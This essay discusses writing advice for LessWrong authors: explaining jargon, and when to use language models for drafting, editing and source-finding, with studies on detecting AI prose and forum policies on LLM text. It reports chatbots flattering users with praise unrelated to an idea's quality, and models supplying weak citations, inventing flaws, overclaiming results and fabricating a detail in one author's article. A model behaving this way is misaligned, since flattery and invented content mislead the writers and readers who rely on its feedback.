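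Her best example is the word "state" in James C. Scott's *Against the Grain*, a book about the earliest states. She was checking the book and had found Scott unusually good at labelling his sources and conclusions. Then she looked up his date for the first walled, territorial state, and a quick search for the first walled city gave a date 3,000 years earlier. Scott wasn't necessarily wrong, because he had specified a state, but she couldn't check him without knowing what he counted as one. She found no definition in the preface, the introduction or the first three chapters. The one Scott eventually gave emphasised walls, tax collection and officials, while the definition she found on Wikipedia required at least four levels of settlement.

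Scott probably knew what he meant by "state", so asking him to define it in his own words wouldn't have exposed any confusion. But his definition would have shown readers how to check the date, and a link to somebody else's could have misled them.

Elizabeth also complains about health agencies saying early in the pandemic that covid wasn't "airborne". To virologists, she says, the word meant that a virus could stay in the air indefinitely, but the public took it to mean that you could catch the disease by breathing. Writers whose readers know less have to look out for words like this, because people don't look up words they already know.

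### Readers who already know the terms

These explanations take up space, and specialists may not want them. Scott Alexander warns in *Half A Month Of Consolation Writing Advice* that a writer has between a few sentences and a few paragraphs before readers drift off, and shouldn't use them to define something everyone already knows. Jargon can also be more precise than its replacement, and shorter. "Mesa-optimizer" is ugly, but an alignment researcher would have a strong case for keeping it if the alternative were writing "a trained network that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal" six times on a page.

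Whether a writer needs to defend an assumption also depends on the reader. Elizabeth praises the historian Bret Devereaux for an essay on Sparta that assumes slavery is bad. She says that arguing for this would have wasted modern readers' time, although the essay would be no use against someone who disagreed. An alignment post for people who already worry about AI can skip the case for worrying, but it would then fail with a sceptic, however well the author explained the terms.

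Parts of Mills's post apply to specialist readers, though he doesn't discuss them separately. Specialists may be less attentive than the author hopes, and the people who read "Goodhart" in different ways weren't all beginners. Mills also tells readers to reverse his advice when necessary, and a writer whose commenters keep saying "we know" should probably explain less. He admits that writing in a more beginner-friendly style can be uncomfortable, but thinks the rewards are worth it.

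A rough calculation suggests that short explanations are usually worth including. At an ordinary reading speed, ten extra words take about two and a half seconds, or about eight minutes across 200 readers. If looking up a term takes a newcomer two minutes, the explanation saves time overall when at least five of the 200 would have had to look it up. These numbers are guesses, and they leave out the newcomers who would have stopped reading and the experts who would have misunderstood. A three-paragraph introduction to machine learning would take more time than it saved for most LessWrong readers, so a link is better.

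Alexander's warning is mainly about openings, so an author can follow it and still explain terms. They can start with the claim, explain each central term in a few words where it first appears, and put longer background in a footnote or behind a link. An author who isn't sure which terms need explaining can give the draft to someone just outside the field and ask what each term means. Asking whether everything was clear works less well, because a reader who misunderstands "Goodhart" would still say yes.

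## What to ask of a language model and what to write yourself

Authors can get feedback on a draft at any hour, without needing LessWrong karma, from a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Mills uses LLMs, though not for the edits he makes through LessWrong's feedback service. Over about ten months, he went from suggesting that authors try an LLM alongside his editing to telling them to keep LLM wording out of their posts.

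In his May 2025 *PSA*, Mills wrote that people could certainly use an LLM as an editor instead of him, and that he tended to run his own blog posts past several. He found them pretty bad at catching subtler inconsistencies, and their rewordings almost always pulled the prose towards their own style. He thought good human editors were still better, though he admitted his bias as an editor, and he advised authors to try both.

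By July Mills was warning people whose writing had started to mix with an LLM's that they were almost certainly producing poor work. In March 2026 he published a post telling people not to let LLMs write for them. He doesn't seem to have written about this at length since, so his latest opinion of what models can do is about nine months old. Companies have released several stronger models since then.

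### Praise and disclaimers

Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* explains that the models have become very good at inferring what a particular user wants to hear. Someone who asks about an AI safety idea and writes like a serious researcher on the verge of a discovery gets the encouragement a loyal assistant would give in a film. Mills wrote in July 2025 that this enthusiasm has nothing to do with the quality of the idea, and that an LLM will call anything more coherent than a 3 out of 10 "good". He based this on experience and gave no measurements.

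Mills says asking a model for brutal honesty doesn't help, because a critic who condemns everything is no more useful than one who praises everything. A writer can check for this by showing a model the draft in one chat and a deliberately broken version in another. If the model responds to both in the same way, its feedback isn't evidence about the quality of the idea.

Some authors try to reassure readers by explaining how carefully they used the LLM. Mills thinks this probably won't work, since plenty of bad LLM-assisted manifestos come with the same explanation. He still advises these authors to write the idea up unassisted.

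There is some evidence that disclosing an LLM's role can increase readers' trust. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), Akpinar, Avula and colleagues had 69 people, most with doctorates, rate abstracts of machine learning papers. On a scale from −2 to 2, LLM-edited abstracts averaged 0.83 for trust among participants who knew how each abstract had been produced, and 0.28 among those who didn't. But the researchers paid participants to read to the end, while Mills is talking about readers who can stop. The labels also came from the researchers, who had no reason to exaggerate anyone's diligence.

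### The argument against LLM prose

Mills's March 2026 argument goes roughly like this:

1. Clear human prose is evidence of clear thought. People who write about something they don't understand produce a mess, and it stays a mess until they sort out the idea.
2. LLM prose breaks that link, because a model will write clearly about an idea that is vague or stupid.
3. LLM prose is also a slog to read.
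4. So attentive readers leave when they recognise it. They doubt that there is a good idea in there, and they expect to be bored looking for it.

Mills says he stops reading LLM prose much sooner than a post with typos, broken English or politics he dislikes. He admits that a half-generated post might contain careful thinking, but he doesn't think it's worth checking whether it does. He doesn't endorse the view that only uncreative people use AI.

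One commenter doubted Mills's first premise, that an unclear idea comes out as a mess, because their own writing got messier the more they thought about a topic. A reply distinguished that premise from the claim that a clear idea comes out clearly. The second claim is often false, because writing is hard, but Mills only needs the first. If unclear ideas always produced messy prose, clear prose would always mean a clear idea. Another commenter made the better objection that people learned in English class, they felt, to say nothing in flowery language, so clear prose is only partial evidence of a clear idea.

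Clear writing could still be useful evidence of a good idea. Suppose 20 of 100 posts contain a good idea, and 14 of those 20 are clearly written, as are 8 of the other 80. Then 64% of the 22 clear posts have a good idea, compared with 20% of all posts. If an LLM rewrites all 100 so that every post is clear, only 20% of the clear posts have a good idea. Mills's second premise therefore holds even if people who use LLMs have ideas as good as anyone else's. His guess that there is probably nothing under the polish also requires either that good ideas are rare to begin with or that people with weak ideas use LLMs more.

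Mills thinks language models can damage a draft's content as well as its wording. If somebody asks Claude for citations and no good ones exist, it will confidently link to weak ones. If they ask it to find flaws in a muddled argument, it will make some up, and the author will hedge against them. Writers who hedge out of habit are at least expressing their own vague unease, but these hedges respond to doubts that nobody had.

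The signs he mentions are:

- structured lists with bold headers, and list items that serve no purpose
- too much framing
- odd, clipped asides in brackets
- a showy contrast or disclaimer every two or three sentences
- bold and italics that feel "desperate"

Mills says language-model writing has many other signs, subtler than an em dash. Several commenters had used em dashes for years, one of them with a keyboard shortcut since 2015. They were unhappy to learn that some readers now treat the dash as a reason to skim.

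Whether LLM prose is a slog depends on the reader and the model. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), expert judges preferred excerpts by trained human writers to AI ones 83% of the time, but ordinary readers did so only 44% of the time. After the researchers trained the AI further on particular authors' books, most of the clichés that had put the experts off disappeared, and the experts preferred the human excerpts only about 38% of the time. But few people who paste a draft into a chatbot will train it this way first.

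Mills reversed his verdict on AI fiction after three months. Early in 2025, in *AI Can't Write Good Fiction*, he complained that AI stories made the most obvious choice at every level, from plot to metaphors. By about June he had tried Claude 4 Opus, and in *ok ai can write pretty good fiction now* he judged that a decent literary review might accept its very short stories. He still expected to get bored after 50 of them, and he may have been right. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* describes a 2026 study of more than 50,000 stories by models including GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The AI stories were more alike than human ones, and their narrators spelled out the theme 77% of the time, compared with 52% for human authors.

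### Whether readers can tell

If readers can't recognise LLM prose, they won't leave because of it. Mills says that people who are paying attention will recognise it. A commenter objected that Mills could never find out if he was wrong, because he would assume that any good LLM prose he failed to recognise was human. Only blind tests avoid this problem. The commenter remembered people who were sure that mp3 files sounded worse than uncompressed music. They noticed the bad mp3s and assumed that any file without an audible difference was uncompressed.

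The best support for Mills comes from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), which used 300 nonfiction articles, half from American newspapers and magazines and half generated by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro. On the first 60, four people who rarely or never used LLMs for writing caught 57% of the AI articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones, so they were more or less guessing. Five people who often used LLMs for writing caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3% of the human ones. The majority vote of those five was wrong on only one of the 300 articles.

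But a reader on LessWrong decides alone, and the five people in the study weren't equally good at spotting AI text. One caught only 17% of the o1-pro articles, and none when the researchers had prompted the model to sound more human. Another wrongly flagged 12% of the human articles over the whole study, so if that person stopped reading whenever they suspected AI, about one human author in eight would lose a reader.

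Other studies are less encouraging for Mills. Akpinar and colleagues asked 33 participants to guess whether an abstract was written by a person, written by an LLM, or written by a person and edited by an LLM. They got 35 of 98 right, about as many as they would have by guessing at random. They identified only 3 of the 33 fully generated abstracts, although the model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small one from 2024. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news articles from 1,054 people, who couldn't reliably tell human writing from the output of any of six LLMs.

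These results are compatible with Mills's claim if the people "paying attention" are like Russell's five readers. Frequently using LLMs for writing seems to help people detect AI text more than a doctorate does, and a whole article is easier to identify than an abstract, which follows a formula whether a person or a model writes it. But Russell's team and Akpinar's both tested models from 2024, so their results don't show how well people would detect text from the models of late 2026.

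Readers can also ask a language model whether a text came from an AI. *Frontier models need only one text* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon were right 94–95% of the time about whether an AI wrote the prose, and 89–90% of the time about whether the ideas came from one. So an author who takes an argument from a chatbot and carefully rewords it may still be found out.

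Mills didn't claim to have settled the factual question, and he told the commenter that if an author can fool him, they both win. But he keeps seeing LLM prose that "just sucks", from authors who don't think there's a problem. If he told people not to use LLM prose unless they were good at it, the ones making the mistake wouldn't realise he meant them. So he tells everyone not to use it, much as he would with cave diving, and expects the few experts to smile and ignore him.

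The commenter was happy with the advice but said they had objected to the factual claim. Mills conceded that "people who are paying attention" was "a heck of a sleight of hand". He also allowed that skilful users might far outnumber the bumbling ones, though he doubted it. The cave-diving answer is a reason for a blunt rule, but it doesn't show that readers can tell.

### Which jobs to hand over

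Mills's rule about wording leaves plenty for an LLM to do:

- **Finding sources.** He says to check them as you would check the work of an eager intern on their first day, and to expect to throw away most or all of them.
- **Checking facts.** He expects the model to miss some errors and to nitpick things that are fine.
- **Fixing typos.** In July 2025 he thought it was almost certainly okay to ask for corrections of "extremely objective" ones.
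- **Clarifying your thinking.** Once it's clear, he says, you can write the text yourself, and you should.

Checking a source means opening it and finding the passage that supports the claim. It also helps to ask the model for background research on a paragraph's claims instead of citations, as one commenter does. A request for citations invites the model to find sources that agree with the author, but background research can reveal that the field settled the question the other way years ago.

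Mills gives the example of an academic paper's abstract that he had to revise in response to reviewers' comments. He had several papers to get through, and the project lead was encouraging him to use AI to meet the deadlines. He gave Claude the paper and the comments and asked for a new abstract. The result looked good, and he was tempted to use it.

Instead he kept Claude's draft as a reminder of which paper this was and what the reviewers wanted, and wrote his own abstract from scratch. While writing, he noticed that Claude had included things the abstract didn't need and emphasised things that weren't very important, which he had missed when skimming. He then showed his version to Claude, which had two nitpicks. He agreed with one and fixed it in his own words.

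Mills doesn't print either abstract, so readers can't judge whether his was better. They might well have liked Claude's. When Akpinar's participants knew which abstracts were LLM-edited, they gave those an average of 1.38 for clarity and the human ones 0.98, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. The participants hadn't read the papers, so they were unlikely to notice if an abstract stressed the wrong result. Mills had the paper in front of him and still missed that problem until he had to decide for himself what each sentence should say.

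### People with good reasons to use one

A commenter on the March post pointed out that most people who write scientific papers aren't native English speakers. Journals won't accept broken English, and without an LLM these writers have to beg a colleague to edit their work for free. LLM English makes them sound intelligent but humourless, which the commenter thought was better than sounding stupid.

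Mills gave his advice on this in July 2025. He was sympathetic, but wanted authors to limit very strictly what the model does, because it would edit or translate the text into its own style and readers would notice. He thought LLM prose put people off more than broken English did, at least on LessWrong, and that LLM translation was probably a bad idea there. That doesn't help an author submitting to a journal. For a forum post, an author can ask the model to list the grammatical mistakes without rewriting anything, then correct them by hand. Some readers will still suspect that an LLM wrote the post. One of Akpinar's participants first took a human-written abstract for the work of a non-native speaker, then decided from its structure that an LLM had perhaps written it.

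Another commenter lets Claude write technical specifications and research papers, because nobody reads those for the prose. Somebody replied that Claude overclaims so often that it can be easier to write the paper yourself. Mills's abstract illustrates the problem, because reporting a result includes choosing what to emphasise and which verb to use. If an LLM had changed "suggest" to "show" in the earlier bug-finding example, the sentence would have overstated the finding.

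Łukasz Stafiniak (2026) gave the fullest defence of LLM prose in *In Defense of Writing With an LLM*, a reply to Mills that he wrote with Claude. He has a full-time job and a blog on philosophy of mind, where he credits every article to Claude. He says that without AI, people like him wouldn't write these articles at all, and that it's easy to defend pure human prose when you write for a living. He also thinks clear prose was always a poor guide to clear thought, since academic philosophy has plenty of muddled thinking in elegant prose and original ideas in nearly unreadable prose.

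Stafiniak acknowledges that the model can develop a user's thesis into a coherent picture that drifts towards what the user would like to be true. Some of the arguments and citations on his blog come from Claude, and he leaves them in because they are interesting, even where he wouldn't have written them himself. He also admits that readers find it harder to tell how firmly he holds a view when the phrasing isn't his.

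In Stafiniak's own article, for example, Claude wrote that a friend had challenged the two of them after reading a draft, and Stafiniak had to add a note in brackets to say that the friend hadn't seen it. He caught the mistake because he knew what his friend had read, but no reader could have. An invented detail about an experiment would be just as hard for a reader to catch, and in alignment research it would matter more. His practice seems reasonable for a blog of openly labelled conjectures, but it is much riskier for a post whose readers have to rely on what the author saw or did.

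### LessWrong's rules on LLM text

LessWrong's moderators had the same worry when they changed their LLM policy, in or shortly before March 2026. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* explains that readers want to know what the author believes. If someone asks why you're so confident of a claim, it doesn't help to answer that you didn't write that sentence and, on reflection, aren't confident at all.

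Under the old guideline, authors who used AI had to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, leave out anything they hadn't verified, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The moderators say the last requirement amounted to a ban, which they enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on everybody else. Under the new rules, authors may publish LLM output if they put it in a special block that names the model.

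| Needs an LLM block | Doesn't need one |
|---|---|
| Text an LLM wrote | Text a person wrote, using facts or arguments found with an LLM's help |
| A person's text that an LLM substantially edited | A person's text that an LLM lightly edited |
| An LLM's text that a person edited | Computer code |

Text that borrows an LLM's phrasing also counts as LLM output. Software scans each post and automatically rejects it if too much unmarked text looks machine-written, and this now applies to established users too. A new user is unlikely to get a post approved if it consists mostly of LLM blocks.

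The line between light and substantial editing is vague. One moderator put it somewhere between changing a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, said he often dictates a rough draft, has Gemini turn it into prose modeled on samples of his past writing, and then edits the result. He asked whether he would have to put whole posts in a block. The moderators said the four posts he linked were fine, and their detector had scored all four at zero. Another user, who worked similarly with Claude, first reported that the results seemed no worse than their normal writing. They later reread the results, found them basically useless and started rewriting everything by hand, though they mostly blamed their own dictation for lacking detail.

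Mills is stricter than the moderators, since he wouldn't use the LLM's text even in a block. An author who follows his procedure for the abstract won't need a block. LessWrong's new editor makes this a little easier, because authors can let an AI assistant comment on a draft without letting it change the text directly.

The EA Forum allows LLM prose but has labelled it automatically since July 2026, with labels ranging from "Partly AI-written" to almost entirely AI-written. Authors can check which label a draft would get by saving it and waiting a few seconds. If they think a label is wrong, they can dispute it by writing to the moderators.
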